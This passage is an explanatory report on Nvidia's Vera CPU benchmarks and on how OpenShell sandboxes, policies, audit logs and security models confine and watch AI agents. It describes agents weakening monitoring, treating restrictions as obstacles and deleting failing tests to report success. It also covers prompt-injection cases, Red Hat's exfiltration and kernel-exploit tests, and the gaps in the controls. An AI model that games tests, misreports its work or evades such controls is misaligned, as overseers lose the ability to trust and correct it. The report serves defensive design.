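That chain is the main reason Nvidia gives for designing its own CPU. In a post on early users of Vera, Nvidia argues that the speed of a single core limits how fast the chain runs. Vera has 88 cores, and its memory can supply them with up to 1.2 terabytes of data a second. Nvidia designed the cores to stay fast when all of them are busy, because a data center may run thousands of agents at once.

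Nvidia reports in its technical post that Vera runs agent sandboxes more than 1.8 times as fast as "the latest x86 CPU", but doesn't identify that processor. In an earlier post, it had put the figure at up to 1.5 times. Even the larger speedup would only modestly shorten a task that consists mostly of waiting for the model. If Vera ran the director's 15 seconds of calculation 1.8 times as fast, the total would fall from 100 seconds to about 93.

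The speedup also depends on which processor Nvidia uses for comparison. Burke (2026), in *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results*, cites an Nvidia result of 1.8 times the performance of a 128-core AMD Turin processor on agent-related programs from SPEC CPU 2026, a standard benchmark. Nvidia's session study gives up to 1.5 times the performance per core of Venice, AMD's next generation. But Nvidia estimated Venice's results on the individual programs from an overall Venice score and its own measurements of Turin. The estimate will be wrong for any program on which Venice improved on Turin by more or less than average.

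Coutand (2026), in *Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds*, gives two more of Nvidia's comparisons. Vera runs agents twice as fast as the most energy-efficient x86 processor, and it supports 1.6 times as many agents per watt as the fastest one. Coutand does not give a speed ratio for Vera and the fastest x86 processor.

CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, measured sandboxes starting more than three times as fast on Vera and agent loops finishing 1.8 times as fast. The second figure is more useful, because an agent may start a sandbox once and then use it for an hour. It also implies that the CPU took up a large part of the loop. If Vera made the CPU's steps exactly three times as fast and changed nothing else, those steps originally took two-thirds of the time. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a large model would gain less.

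Burke also reports that CoreWeave got ten times as much work per watt from Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform as from the Blackwell generation. That result doesn't apply to the new server, which pairs Vera with Blackwell GPUs.

Several other companies have tested Vera on their own workloads. DeepInfra, which hosts AI models, ran one of its agent workloads on four processor designs. StorageNewsletter's *Benchmark Study from DeepInfra Confirms Nvidia Vera CPU Outperforms Leading CPUs* calls the test independent, although Nvidia gave DeepInfra early access as part of a select group. Modal, which runs sandboxes for customers, measured up to twice the throughput on Vera as on a comparable Intel machine. But this was an internal benchmark, and it did not test the performance of live agents, as EconoTimes' *Modal's Vera Benchmark Leaves Live Agent Performance Untested* (2026) pointed out.

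The database company Kinetica tested an early Vera board with its own open-source benchmark. Vera beat a 96-core AMD processor in all 51 measurements and was about 2.6 times as fast.

| Tester | Work | Compared with | Result for Vera | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Coding tasks by agents | "Traditional CPUs" | 1.5 times as fast | Coutand |
| DeepInfra | Coordinating agents | Best x86 processor tested | Up to 2.2 times as fast | Coutand |
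| Modal | Running sandboxes | Comparable Intel machine | Up to 2 times the throughput | EconoTimes |
| Daytona | Starting 1,000 sandboxes | x86 | 10.8 seconds against 88.4 | Coutand |
| DuckLabs | Database queries | Intel Xeon 6 | About 1.5 times the median performance | Coutand |
| Kinetica | Database queries | 96-core AMD processor | About 2.6 times as fast | Kinetica |

These results make it likely that Vera is fast for agent work. Most of the gains are between 1.5 and 3 times, from companies with quite different software. Daytona's sandboxes started about eight times as fast, while CoreWeave's figure was a little over three, so the gain evidently depends on how a company sets up its sandboxes, and buyers can't plan around a single number. Many of the testers also sell services they may run on Vera, and companies with disappointing results have less reason to publish them.

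In a test by Starburst, which makes software for querying company data, Vera had about three times the query throughput of an Intel Xeon 6 but at most 1.85 times the CPU efficiency, according to Plushcap's *Starburst Enterprise Intelligence Platform on NVIDIA Vera*. Starburst says the Intel machine had 176 virtual CPUs and the Vera machine had 176 cores. A virtual CPU on an Intel machine is usually half a core, so the Vera machine may have had twice as many cores. Efficiency is probably the fairer measure of the processor, and by that measure Vera was about level with AMD's Zen 5 chips.

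These companies tested only the CPU used in the Vera RTX PRO Server, so their results can't confirm the 200-times figure, which depends mostly on the server's GPUs.

### Moving from x86 to Arm

A company that buys the server also has to move some of its software to a different family of processors. Vera is Arm-compatible, so a program compiled for x86 won't run on it directly. Either the program's maker has to supply an Arm version or the company has to run the program through an emulator, which slows it down.

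For much modern software, this work is already done. Coutand reports that the database company ClickHouse ran its standard program on Vera without special tuning, and that performance rose almost in proportion to the number of cores, up to 176. Python scripts usually need no changes either, although the compiled libraries they use must exist for Arm. Older in-house programs and commercial packages supported only on x86 are more likely to cause trouble. If a company uses agents to write software for x86 servers, tests in an Arm sandbox may miss faults that appear only on x86.

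C.R. Howdyshell, chief executive of Advizex, which sells and installs Nvidia systems, told Martin that many customers are new to Arm and comfortable with x86. Large companies set technical standards and keep to them until a replacement is proven, so Howdyshell expects "a heavier lift initially" and thinks the first buyers will be early adopters. Howdyshell's doubt is more credible because Advizex would profit from selling the servers.

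Howdyshell also thinks that performance, value for money and availability could win customers over. HPE makes a stronger case for switching. In June 2026 it announced a server with Vera, and its vice president John Carter compared an x86 processor to a two-lane highway in a traffic jam, where a higher speed limit doesn't help. Carter said Vera adds lanes because of how its cores share memory. Burke (2026), in *HPE’s Big Nvidia Vera CPU Bet*, also quotes Carter praising Nvidia for concentrating on specific workloads. That is a much better reason to add Vera machines for agents than to replace every x86 server a company owns.

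Vera's memory uses under 30 watts, according to Nvidia's technical post, compared with well over 100 for the type common in x86 servers. The saving would be small next to the power the GPUs draw in an eight-GPU server, but it matters more in a rack that contains only CPUs.

Arm servers are also less novel than they were. Roach (2026) reports in *Nvidia has shipped 'hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers'* that Nvidia has shipped hundreds of thousands of standalone servers with Grace, its previous Arm processor. Martin reports that Nvidia expected $20 billion in CPU sales in 2026, compared with a projected $27.1 billion for Intel's whole data center business. Still, Liang (2026) argues in *Nvidia's Vera targets AI server growth, with CSP adoption the key test* that Nvidia needs the large cloud providers to adopt Vera at scale before it can challenge Intel and AMD in servers. When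 Nvidia launched Vera in March, it listed Alibaba, ByteDance, Meta and Oracle's cloud business among the customers working with it on deployment.

A company may soon be able to try its software on Vera before buying a server. *Nvidia and CoreWeave rethink agentic AI infrastructure* (Gayton, 2026) reports that CoreWeave plans to rent out Vera processors on their own. If the software needs x86, the company can still buy an RTX PRO server with an Intel or AMD processor and run CUDA-X tools on its GPUs.

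## How OpenShell confines a running agent

A sandbox protects an organization only as well as the software that sets its boundaries, no matter how fast the sandbox runs. Nvidia built OpenShell to set those boundaries for any agent, whatever model or harness it uses.

Nvidia released OpenShell in March 2026. It was still in early preview on 1 June, when *Enterprise Software Leaders Build AI Agents With NVIDIA* (Nvidia, 2026) announced joint work with Microsoft. Windows would get new built-in features for identifying and containing agents, and OpenShell would add further policy controls. On 10 November the Cloud Native Computing Foundation accepted OpenShell as an early-stage project (CNCF, 2026, *Welcoming OpenShell to the CNCF*). According to Barkley, the organizations that build OpenShell into their products will govern it. Delgado wrote on 1 December that Perplexity would add OpenShell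 to its Windows app as a beta feature later that week.

### Why the limits are outside the agent

Nvidia wrote in October that "an agent cannot govern itself." An agent works out its steps as it goes, so nobody can review them all in advance, and it may put its goal ahead of safety. Nvidia therefore wants to set limits in the infrastructure around the agent. *How Autonomous AI Agents Become Secure by Design With NVIDIA OpenShell* contrasts this with adding security to the model or the application.

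The argument works well for an agent that has simply made a mistake. Suppose an agent mistakes a company's live database for the test copy and starts deleting old records. An instruction to leave the live database alone doesn't help, because the agent thinks it is working on the test copy. Asking the agent to check its own work may not help either, since the check can start from the same error. The deletion still fails if the sandbox has no route to the live database.

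Injected text is a harder case. CNCF's *OpenShell on Kubernetes* (2026) points out that agents often act on text they pulled from the internet a minute earlier. Red Hat's *Layered sandboxing for AI agents* (2026) cites Microsoft research from June on instructions hidden in proposed code changes, which could make agents in automated build systems leak secrets. The same model chooses the agent's actions and judges whether they are safe, so a successful injection can corrupt both. The injection can't rewrite a network rule that other software enforces, but an attacker can still aim for something the rules permit, such as sending data to an approved address.

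An agent can also pursue its task too hard and treat a restriction as an obstacle, as OpenAI's agents may have done when they weakened the company's monitoring. Long tasks give it many chances to do this. If a model obeys an instruction 99% of the time and each occasion is independent, the chance that it obeys on all of 300 occasions is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A properly enforced access rule blocks the 300th forbidden attempt just as it blocks the first. But a persistent agent may still find a permitted way to do the same harm, or ask an operator for more access and get it.

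Nvidia is right about the limits on what an agent can reach, and the evidence supports not relying on an agent's own restraint as the only safeguard. But Nvidia's slogan goes further than the evidence. Within those limits, the model's training and instructions still prevent much of the harm. The enforcement software can also have bugs, and people can write policies that are too loose.

### Gateway, sandbox and supervisor

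To start an agent, a developer requests a sandbox from the gateway, the program that manages all of an organization's sandboxes. The gateway checks who the developer is, keeps a record of every sandbox and delivers the policies. Container or virtual machine software then creates the agent's environment and a separate supervisor, with a private channel between them, according to Nvidia's *Architecture* page. The supervisor confirms that the boundary is in place before it lets the agent start.

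The sandbox uses the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to restrict files and processes. Every program must go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection. A kernel feature called Landlock limits which folders the agent can read or change. Another, seccomp, blocks operations an agent shouldn't need, such as reading another program's memory. The agent also runs without administrator rights.

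By default, the agent can change files in its working folder and the temporary folder, and can read but not change the main system folders. It can't open other folders unless the policy lists them, according to Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*.

These limits also apply to any program the agent writes and runs, according to Nvidia's *OpenShell* product page. So they cover file access that doesn't pass through the harness.

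The sandbox can reach the network only through the supervisor. For each request, the sandbox identifies the program making it and passes the request to the supervisor, which checks the program, destination and port (the numbered channel a service uses) against the policy. If a rule matches, the supervisor opens the connection itself and relays the traffic. Otherwise, it rejects the request.

The agent can't get a request approved by giving a false program name, because the sandbox gets the program's identity from the operating system. OpenShell also records a fingerprint of the program file on first use and refuses later requests if the file has changed. An organization still has to start with a trustworthy file, since the fingerprint shows only whether the file has changed since first use.

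In Nvidia's June documentation, the supervisor ran inside each sandbox, next to the agent it was meant to restrict. Nvidia has since moved it outside the sandbox. The agent's side now holds no real service credentials and no key for issuing access tokens, so an attacker who takes over the sandbox can't use it to impersonate the supervisor.

If the connection between the two breaks, the sandbox freezes the agent. If the supervisor doesn't reconnect within a limited time, OpenShell shuts the agent down. This is safer than letting the agent continue unchecked, but a supervisor fault can interrupt hours of work.

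Operators can change network rules while an agent runs, but they have to recreate the sandbox to change its file or process limits. A hurried approval mid-task can therefore give the agent access to a new network address but not to a new folder.

### Credentials and access to AI models

OpenShell gives the agent a placeholder instead of a password or access key. The placeholder is a meaningless string that stands for the real credential. When the agent sends a request containing it, the supervisor checks the request and then substitutes the real credential. If injected text causes the agent to reveal everything it has, the attacker gets the placeholder, not the real credential.

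This protects the credential from theft but not from misuse. An agent with permission to delete records through a service can still delete the wrong ones, even if it never sees the credential.

OpenShell controls access to AI models in a similar way. The harness runs in the sandbox, but the model usually runs elsewhere, so each call to the model is a network request. A new sandbox has no access to any model service until someone attaches one. According to Nvidia's *About Inference Routing*, an agent currently reaches a hosted model by calling the service's usual address with a placeholder key. OpenShell checks the destination, the program and the type of request before it supplies the real key.

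The earlier design gave organizations more control over the choice of model. In May 2026, according to Nvidia's *Inference Routing*, programs could call a special address inside the sandbox. OpenShell removed any credentials they supplied, added the organization's own and replaced the requested model with the one the operator had chosen. But every sandbox on a gateway had to share one provider and one model. Sandboxes can now use different providers, and the model is set in the agent's own software. An organization that wants to restrict its agents to one approved model will probably need another check, or a server that offers only that model.

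Neither design keeps private data away from a hosted model, because the agent has to send the model its working text to get a response. A local model avoids this. In Nvidia's walkthrough with Pi, *Isolate AI coding agents like Pi with kernel-level policies*, the policy starts with a single network address, that of a model server on the same machine.

Nvidia promised in June that OpenShell on Windows would choose between local and cloud models according to the user's privacy policies, and disguise personal information in queries it sent to the cloud. ServiceNow's Arc already routes work in a different way. Delgado says it uses smaller, cheaper models and moves up to larger ones when needed. That can save money, but it protects data only if the smaller model runs somewhere the user trusts.

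### Containers and virtual machines

OpenShell can create sandboxes using Docker, Podman, Kubernetes or a virtual machine. Docker and Podman run containers, which package a program with the files it needs. Kubernetes manages containers across many machines, in groups called pods. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel.

| Method | Typical use | Where the supervisor runs | What blocks direct network access |
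|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | Development on one machine | Its own container | Networking is off in the agent's container |
| Podman | Workstations, without administrator rights | Its own container | Networking is off in the agent's container |
| Kubernetes | Clusters of machines | Its own pod | Network rules allow only the connection to the supervisor |
| Virtual machine | Agents that need a separate kernel | A process on the host machine | The virtual machine has no network device |

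The same policy works with all four, but the isolation isn't equally strong. Ordinary containers share the kernel of the machine they run on. OpenShell's file limits depend on that kernel, so a serious flaw in it can undermine them.

Red Hat tested this in July on three setups with the same configuration, coding agent and model. One used only OpenShell, one used only a virtual machine, and one ran OpenShell inside a virtual machine. Red Hat tried two attacks on each. In the first, testers directly ran a command to send secrets to an outside address, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have resisted. The second used a known flaw in the Linux kernel.

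OpenShell alone blocked the data leak but not the kernel attack, which compromised the host machine. The virtual machine alone stopped the kernel attack but not the data leak, while the combined setup stopped both.

Red Hat isn't a fully independent tester, because it contributes to OpenShell and sells the virtual machine technology. Two attacks are also too few to show how OpenShell would hold up against a wide range of attacks. Still, the result fits how the two protections work, and Red Hat reported a serious failure in software it helps build.

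The test predates the supervisor's move out of the sandbox. That move should make the supervisor harder to attack, but under Docker its container still shares a kernel with the agent's container, so organizations whose agents run code from strangers have good reason to use virtual machines.

### One coding agent, three actions

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug reported in the company's online issue tracker. The developer copies one repository, a project's folder of code, into the sandbox. The policy lets the agent change files in the repository, contact its model and read reports in the tracker. The sandbox also contains a folder of shared settings, which the policy doesn't list.

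The agent first edits a file in the repository. The kernel checks the file's location against the limits the sandbox applied before the agent started, and allows the edit without involving the supervisor or gateway. The edit succeeds as normal, and nobody has to approve it. The developer's original doesn't change until the developer copies the changes back.

Next, the agent tries to read the folder of shared settings. The kernel blocks the attempt and returns the usual Linux error, "Permission denied". The agent may try again or look for the settings elsewhere, but the kernel will keep blocking that folder. Files that the developer never copied or connected to the sandbox are even better protected, because they don't exist inside it.

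To read the bug report, the agent then sends the tracker a request with a placeholder for the access key. The sandbox identifies the program and forwards the request to the supervisor, which decides whether to allow it by checking the program, address and port. This policy also has rules for individual requests, so the supervisor confirms that the request is to read a report, not change one. It then adds the real key, which the agent never sees, contacts the tracker and returns the reply to the agent.

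If the agent tried to close the report instead, the supervisor could refuse and return a "403 Forbidden" message that describes the violation. The error is vaguer when an agent tries to reach an address missing from the policy. In Nvidia's walkthrough, Pi showed only "Connection error" when it tried to open an unlisted website, though the log recorded that the policy had blocked it. An agent could easily mistake that for a broken website and waste several steps, so the network limits are worth describing in its instructions.

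### Limits in Nvidia's own documentation

OpenShell stops the agent from closing the bug report only if enforcement is turned on. By default, it logs violations of its rules for individual requests but lets the requests through. Nvidia sensibly recommends starting this way while a team checks that the rules fit the work, then switching to enforcement. A team that forgets to switch will have a record of forbidden changes but won't prevent them. OpenShell blocks unlisted addresses under either setting.

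Nvidia also warns that every address the agent can reach is a possible route for leaking data. Permissions can easily be broader than the task needs. In the walkthrough, the user lets Pi read one introductory file on GitHub, but the new rule covers the whole GitHub address that serves such files, so Pi can read files from any public repository.

OpenShell relies on the operating system to protect files, so it now requires Linux 6.2 or a version with equivalent features. It won't start an agent without its basic file protections. By default, if OpenShell can't apply one of an organization's additional file rules, it may skip the rule and issue a high-severity warning. A stricter setting makes it refuse to start instead. On Kubernetes, the network barrier works only if the cluster's network software enforces it.

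In May, Nvidia's *Support Matrix* listed Linux and Macs with Apple chips as supported. Windows support was experimental and relied on WSL 2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. Perplexity's beta brings OpenShell to an ordinary Windows app, but a beta is weak evidence that the software is ready for sensitive work.

Support for graphics processors (GPUs) matters for the rest of Nvidia's announcement because the finance director's agent can't run cuDF inside a sandbox without access to a GPU. In June, OpenShell's page on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, described GPU support as experimental and told users to "expect rough edges and breaking changes". Nvidia's current security guidance recommends an extra protection for Kubernetes that makes it harder for an agent to affect the host machine, but Nvidia hasn't verified that this protection works with GPUs. A company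 that wants both speed and confinement should test the combination before relying on it.

OpenShell is also changing quickly. The latest version in late September was 0.1.2, according to Nvidia's documentation. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* lists version 0.1.6 on 27 October and 0.1.7 a week later. Version 0.1.6 prevents gateways from starting unless their operators have set up authentication, which is an improvement. Version 0.1.7 changed the log format in a way that could break existing monitoring tools. CNCF places OpenShell in its "Sandbox" category, for experimental projects that haven't been widely tested in production.

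### Harm that uses only permitted access

Even a perfect version of OpenShell couldn't stop every harmful act. Suppose a coding agent can't fix a bug, so it deletes the tests that reveal it. The remaining tests pass, and the agent reports success. OpenShell wouldn't block this because the agent changed only files in the repository, which the policy allows.

The same deletion would be right if the tests were out of date. A rule based only on the program and the file must allow both deletions or block both, because the kernel receives the same request each time and has no access to the reason for it.

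Narrower permissions can help. The developer could make the test folder read-only, so that the agent has to fix the code or report failure. But then the agent can't update tests that are out of date, and the developer has to recreate the sandbox to change the file rule. This works best when the developer knows in advance which files the agent shouldn't change.

Human approval is more flexible. OpenShell already refers requests for unlisted network addresses to an operator, who has to judge whether the task justifies the new address. An approval lasts until someone deletes the sandbox. The harness would have to request approval for a file deletion inside the repository.

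Requiring a person to approve every action would be impractical. If an agent made 300 tool calls an hour and a person spent ten seconds on each, approvals would take 50 minutes of every hour. People who approve hundreds of harmless actions are also likely to stop reading them carefully. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting customer records or releasing software to the public.

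A second AI model can compare an action with the original request and the agent's earlier steps. It might detect that the agent removed the tests instead of fixing the bug as the developer asked. But it can misjudge the agent's purpose or be misled by the same injected text as the agent.

Working on a copy of the repository limits the damage if all of these safeguards fail. The developer can compare the agent's changes with the original before accepting them, and can restore a deleted test in seconds. When an agent works directly on a live database, the developer has no such opportunity, so the inconvenience of tight permissions and human approval is easier to justify.

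## How organizations set, check and audit an agent's permissions

OpenShell enforces any policy it is given, even a carelessly written one, so an organization has to decide who writes the policy, who may change it, how to check it before use and what records to keep.

A developer usually supplies a policy when creating a sandbox. If not, OpenShell applies the default policy in its standard sandbox image, according to Nvidia's *Default Policy Reference*. The default covers common agent work, but it can't account for what a company wants, for example, its finance agent to access.

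A policy is a plain text file in YAML, a format for settings. Nvidia points out that a company can keep these files in version control and review every change, as programmers do with code. It makes sense for the team that needs the agent to draft the policy and a security team to approve it, because the first team has a reason to ask for broad access.

### A short policy, line by line

The policy below would let the finance director's agent fetch figures from an internal web service. It follows the format in Nvidia's *Customize Sandbox Policies*.

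```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  include_workdir: true
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc]
  read_write: [/tmp]
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
network_policies:
  sales_data:
    name: sales-data
    endpoints:
      - host: sales.example.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        access: read-only
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/python3
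```

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `version` | The version of the policy format |
| `filesystem_policy` | Starts the file rules; the agent can't open any folder they leave out |
| `include_workdir` | The agent can read and change its working folder |
| `read_only` | The agent can read these system folders but not change them |
| `read_write` | The agent can also change the temporary folder |
| `landlock`, `compatibility` | The sandbox won't start if the kernel can't apply every file rule |
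| `network_policies` | Starts the network rules; OpenShell blocks any destination they leave out |
| `sales_data`, `name` | Labels for this rule, the second of which appears in logs |
| `endpoints`, `host`, `port` | The address and port the agent may contact |
| `protocol` | OpenShell examines each web request, not just its destination |
| `enforcement` | OpenShell blocks forbidden requests instead of only logging them |
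| `access` | The agent may fetch information but not send changes |
| `binaries`, `path` | Only Python may use this connection |

The last line is broader than it looks because OpenShell identifies the program file, so a rule that allows Python allows every Python script the agent writes. The effect of the `access` line depends on the web service. Nvidia's *Policy Schema Reference* defines read-only access as three types of web request (GET, HEAD and OPTIONS). These normally leave data unchanged, but a badly designed service might delete a record in response to one.

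Many companies would connect the agent directly to a database instead. OpenShell can then control which program connects to which database, but it doesn't inspect the queries, so the policy can't allow reading while blocking deletion. To do that, the company has to give the agent a read-only database account. OpenShell has a similar gap with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A policy can allow an MCP tool by name but can't limit what the agent asks it to do. For example, a rule that lets an agent issue refunds can't cap the amount.

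OpenShell gives sandboxes with a GPU, such as those running agents that use cuDF, slightly wider file access than sandboxes without one. It makes `/proc`, a system folder with information about running programs, writable because CUDA programs need to write to it.

### Changing the rules during a task

File and process rules stay fixed once a sandbox starts, but an operator can change most network rules while it runs. The supervisor then closes connections that the agent opened under the old rules, so the agent can't keep sending data through a connection that the new policy forbids. If the original policy allowed no direct connections of the kind databases use, adding the first one requires a new sandbox, because OpenShell installs the necessary components only at the start.

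The gateway checks a complete new policy before storing it, and if it finds a conflict, the old policy stays in force. A faulty policy can occasionally get past the gateway and fail the supervisor's check. By default, the supervisor then blocks all new network connections until it receives a valid policy. Operators can have it keep the last valid policy running instead, which avoids interrupting the agent. But if they were changing the policy to stop a leak, the leak would continue.

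Small edits can also grant more access than intended. Each network rule allows every program it lists to reach every address it lists, so a rule with two programs and three addresses allows 2 × 3 = 6 combinations. Suppose a developer wants one new program to reach one new address and adds both to that rule. The rule now allows 3 × 4 = 12 combinations, five more than the developer wanted. OpenShell's command for small edits rejects such a change unless the developer has declared all the added combinations. The command can also put the new permission in a separate rule.

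An administrator can impose one global policy on every sandbox, and OpenShell then refuses changes to individual sandboxes' policies until someone removes the global one. This is useful in an emergency, for example to cut every agent off from a compromised website. It works poorly for everyday use because it replaces each sandbox's policy instead of limiting what that policy can allow, so a coding agent and a finance agent would have identical permissions.

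### How an agent asks for more access

Suppose the director's agent needs a competitor's prices from a website that its policy doesn't list. OpenShell has a feature for this, the policy advisor, which is off by default. Nvidia's *Use Policy Advisor* describes how it works.

OpenShell blocks the agent's first request. If it inspects requests to that address, it also returns the details the agent needs to propose a rule, including the program, address and type of request. The agent reads a skill that OpenShell has placed in the sandbox, drafts a narrow rule and submits it to the gateway. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the proposal. If the developer approves it, the agent waits until the new rule is active and retries the request. Otherwise, the agent receives the developer's reason, such as "Scope this to docs/ paths only", and can submit a narrower version.

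The agent also submits an explanation, but approval covers only the rule itself. This is sensible because an agent manipulated by injected text could write a convincing explanation for a harmful rule. The advisor can't open a route into the company's private network by itself. If a website's name resolves to a private address, OpenShell blocks the connection until a developer explicitly permits that address.

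Reviewing agents' requests takes a lot of developer time when there are many agents. If 500 agents each make four requests a day and a developer spends two minutes on each request, the reviews take about 67 hours a day.

### Checking a policy against a ceiling

OpenShell's policy prover automates part of the review. An organization first sets a ceiling, the most that an agent's policy may allow. The prover then checks whether a policy stays within that ceiling. It uses formal verification, which proves a property mathematically instead of testing examples.

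For example, the ceiling *C* might allow an agent to read two databases and contact one website, site A. The proposed policy *P* adds site B.

*C* = {read sales, read stock, contact A}

*P* = {read sales, read stock, contact A, contact B}

The policy passes only if every permission in *P* is also in *C*, or *P* ⊆ *C*. To find out, the prover looks for a permission that is in *P* but not in *C*:

*P* \ *C* = {contact B}

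The result isn't empty, so the policy fails, and "contact B" is the counterexample. The organization can reject the new permission or raise the ceiling. A policy that allowed only reading the sales database and contacting site A would pass, because a policy may allow less than the ceiling does.

This example is easy to check by eye, but real policies are harder because a single pattern can match an unlimited number of addresses. Suppose the ceiling lets an agent fetch any page under `/sales/` or `/stock/` on an internal service. A developer replaces two rules with one that allows `/s*/october`, where the asterisk stands for any text. The new rule covers the October sales and stock pages, as intended, but also `/salaries/october`. A reviewer could easily miss that, as could a test that tried only the sales and stock pages.

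The prover turns both policies into logical formulas so that it doesn't have to list every address. It then checks whether any request could satisfy the first formula and violate the second. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) discusses how to do this with Z3, a Microsoft program that either finds such a request or proves that none exists. Amazon's cloud business has already used similar proofs on its customers' access policies.

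If the check succeeds, every request the policy allows is within the ceiling, including requests nobody thought to test. This is a much stronger result than a reviewer's approval, but it assumes that the formulas represent the policy correctly and that OpenShell enforces the policy as written.

The proof can't show whether the ceiling is well chosen. In the example, the ceiling lets the agent read sales data and contact site A. If site A accepts uploads, the agent can send it the sales data, and a policy identical to the ceiling would still pass. "Read sales" may also oversimplify the real permission. With a direct database connection, the database account's permissions determine whether the agent can also change data, and OpenShell's policy doesn't include them.

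The project's developers have also worked on using the prover to approve requests. In May 2026, GitHub contributor zredlined (2026) submitted a change that lets the gateway compare an agent's current policy with the one it requests. If the prover reports no new findings, the gateway approves the request in about a second. Otherwise, the request waits for a person, who sees the prover's evidence. *Use Policy Advisor*, however, describes a developer deciding on every proposal, so an organization should check how the version it uses works.

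Automatic approval would save most of those 67 hours if most requests were routine, but it would make the ceiling more important. If a company automatically approved every request within the ceiling, an agent could gradually collect every permission the ceiling allowed. The company should therefore set a separate, tight ceiling for each kind of agent.

OpenShell's policy format may change. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) explains that OpenShell is adopting Cedar, an open policy language that began at Amazon, partly because a computer can always determine whether one Cedar policy allows more than another. Raman also sees Cedar as a step toward rules that depend on the order of events. Such a rule could forbid an agent to contact any website after it has read customer data, which would deal with the upload problem better than a fixed list of permissions.

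### What an auditor could reconstruct

OpenShell logs every decision to allow or deny a connection, according to Agent Security Index. For a denied connection, the log includes the destination, the program and the reason. OpenShell can export these records in the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a shared standard for security events, so a company can search them with the tools it already uses for its other systems.

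Suppose sales figures appear on an outside website, and an auditor wants to know whether the director's agent sent them. The log could contain the agent's first blocked request to the site, the rule the agent proposed, the approval, the time the new policy took effect and the request that followed. OpenShell also keeps numbered revisions of each sandbox's policy, so the auditor could retrieve the rules in force at the time. If the company kept its policy files under version control, the auditor could also see who had reviewed the original policy.

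OpenShell's log would still be incomplete. If OpenShell checked only the destination of a connection, the log can't show what the agent sent. The auditor would need the database's own log to see queries sent over a direct database connection. The kernel allows file changes in permitted folders without involving the supervisor, so OpenShell's log probably won't include them. An auditor also can't tell from a log of connections why the agent did something. Since November, agents have been able to send OpenShell users more detailed traces of their steps, but these come from inside the sandbox and are less trustworthy than the supervisor's records.

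An approval record is most useful if it identifies who gave the approval, so a company should check that it does before relying on the log. The company should also copy the records to a system that the developers running the agents can't edit. Otherwise, someone who approved a bad rule could remove the evidence.

Nvidia's documentation also lists workspaces and gateway interceptors, which matter for larger organizations. Workspaces in software like this usually separate one team's resources from another's. An interceptor generally examines a request before the main program acts on it, so a company could probably use one at the gateway to add its own check, such as requiring a ticket number for every policy change.

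### Comparison with US government guidance

Federal agencies already follow general rules on permissions and records. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets these out in Special Publication 800-53, its catalog of security controls for government systems. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting the catalog to AI, with separate sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents.

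OpenShell fits several of the catalog's existing controls well. Its rules for each program and address support least privilege, which means giving users and programs only the access they need. Its stored policy revisions help with change control, and its exported logs help with auditing.

Separation of duties depends more on the organization. The catalog calls for dividing sensitive tasks so that one person can't misuse a system alone. In Nvidia's description of the policy advisor, a developer approves the agent's request, and that could be the same developer who started the agent and wrote its policy. An agency would need its own rule requiring someone else to approve the request.

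### Who controls OpenShell

An organization that builds its controls on OpenShell also depends on whoever maintains the code. Nvidia's November donation of OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation is meant to spread responsibility for maintaining it. OpenShell is now one of the foundation's 231 projects, according to CNCF (2026).

OpenShell entered at the foundation's lowest level, "Sandbox", a name unrelated to the sandboxes agents run in. To enter, a project must apply and pass a review, but it doesn't need a record of production use. To reach the next level, "Incubating", it needs some successful production users and "a healthy pool of contributors". "Graduated" projects are stable and widely adopted.

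Acceptance at the lowest level doesn't necessarily end the donor's control. Google donated gVisor, its software for isolating containers, to the same foundation a few weeks earlier. According to *gVisor is being donated to CNCF* (Perot and Chen, 2026), Google applied on 7 September, and the foundation accepted the project three weeks later. People outside Google would gain the right to approve code changes over the following weeks. The project would introduce voting by organization only in the months after that, so that Google could no longer make governance decisions alone.

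Nvidia has published less detail about OpenShell. Barkley didn't name the maintainers or explain how the companies supposed to govern the project would vote. Barkley reported tens of thousands of contributions in less than a year but didn't say how many came from outside Nvidia. Nvidia still seems to lead the technical work, since Raman explained the move to Cedar on Nvidia's research site the day before the foundation announced the donation.

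Donating OpenShell to a neutral foundation has so far reduced dependence on Nvidia only somewhat. The Apache 2.0 license already allowed anyone to change the code and continue the project without Nvidia. The foundation makes it easier for competitors to contribute, but if Nvidia withdrew its engineers, others would have to know the code well enough to fix security flaws quickly. Red Hat is the clearest candidate to do this, since it contributes to OpenShell and includes it in its OpenShift AI platform, although only as a developer preview.

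## Security models and separate hardware that watch agents as they act

A policy can stay within its ceiling and still let the finance director's agent upload sales figures to an approved website. Stopping that upload requires judging the particular action, and Groq 3 LPX can run AI models that make such judgments quickly. Nvidia is also developing Sentry, which monitors agents from a separate processor, where they can't easily tamper with it.

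### How a security model reaches a decision

An agent security model assesses what an agent has read or proposes to do, and other software then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person.

A company can monitor agents with an ordinary language model, which writes out an answer. A newer type, the decision model, instead produces a single decision with probabilities, according to Nvidia's *Reduce Decision-Model Latency for Agent Security with NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare released a decision model called Clef on 1 October (*Introducing Clef*, 2026). Clef's documentation gives blocking a request and escalating to a human as typical decisions. Cloudflare says the agent's software doesn't have to wait for the model to write out its reasoning.

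Suppose the director's agent opens the complaint that hides an instruction to send out the customer list. A decision model might put the probability of an injection at 93%. The company could block anything above 90%, refer anything between 50% and 90% to a person, and allow the rest. Lower thresholds would catch more attacks but also stop more harmless work.

If the security model has also read the director's question, it has a chance of detecting that nobody asked for an upload.

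### How many checks a task needs

Nvidia's post describes an "agent watchdog" that checks users' messages, the agent's requests to outside language models and the models' replies. It also checks each tool call before it runs and the result it returns.

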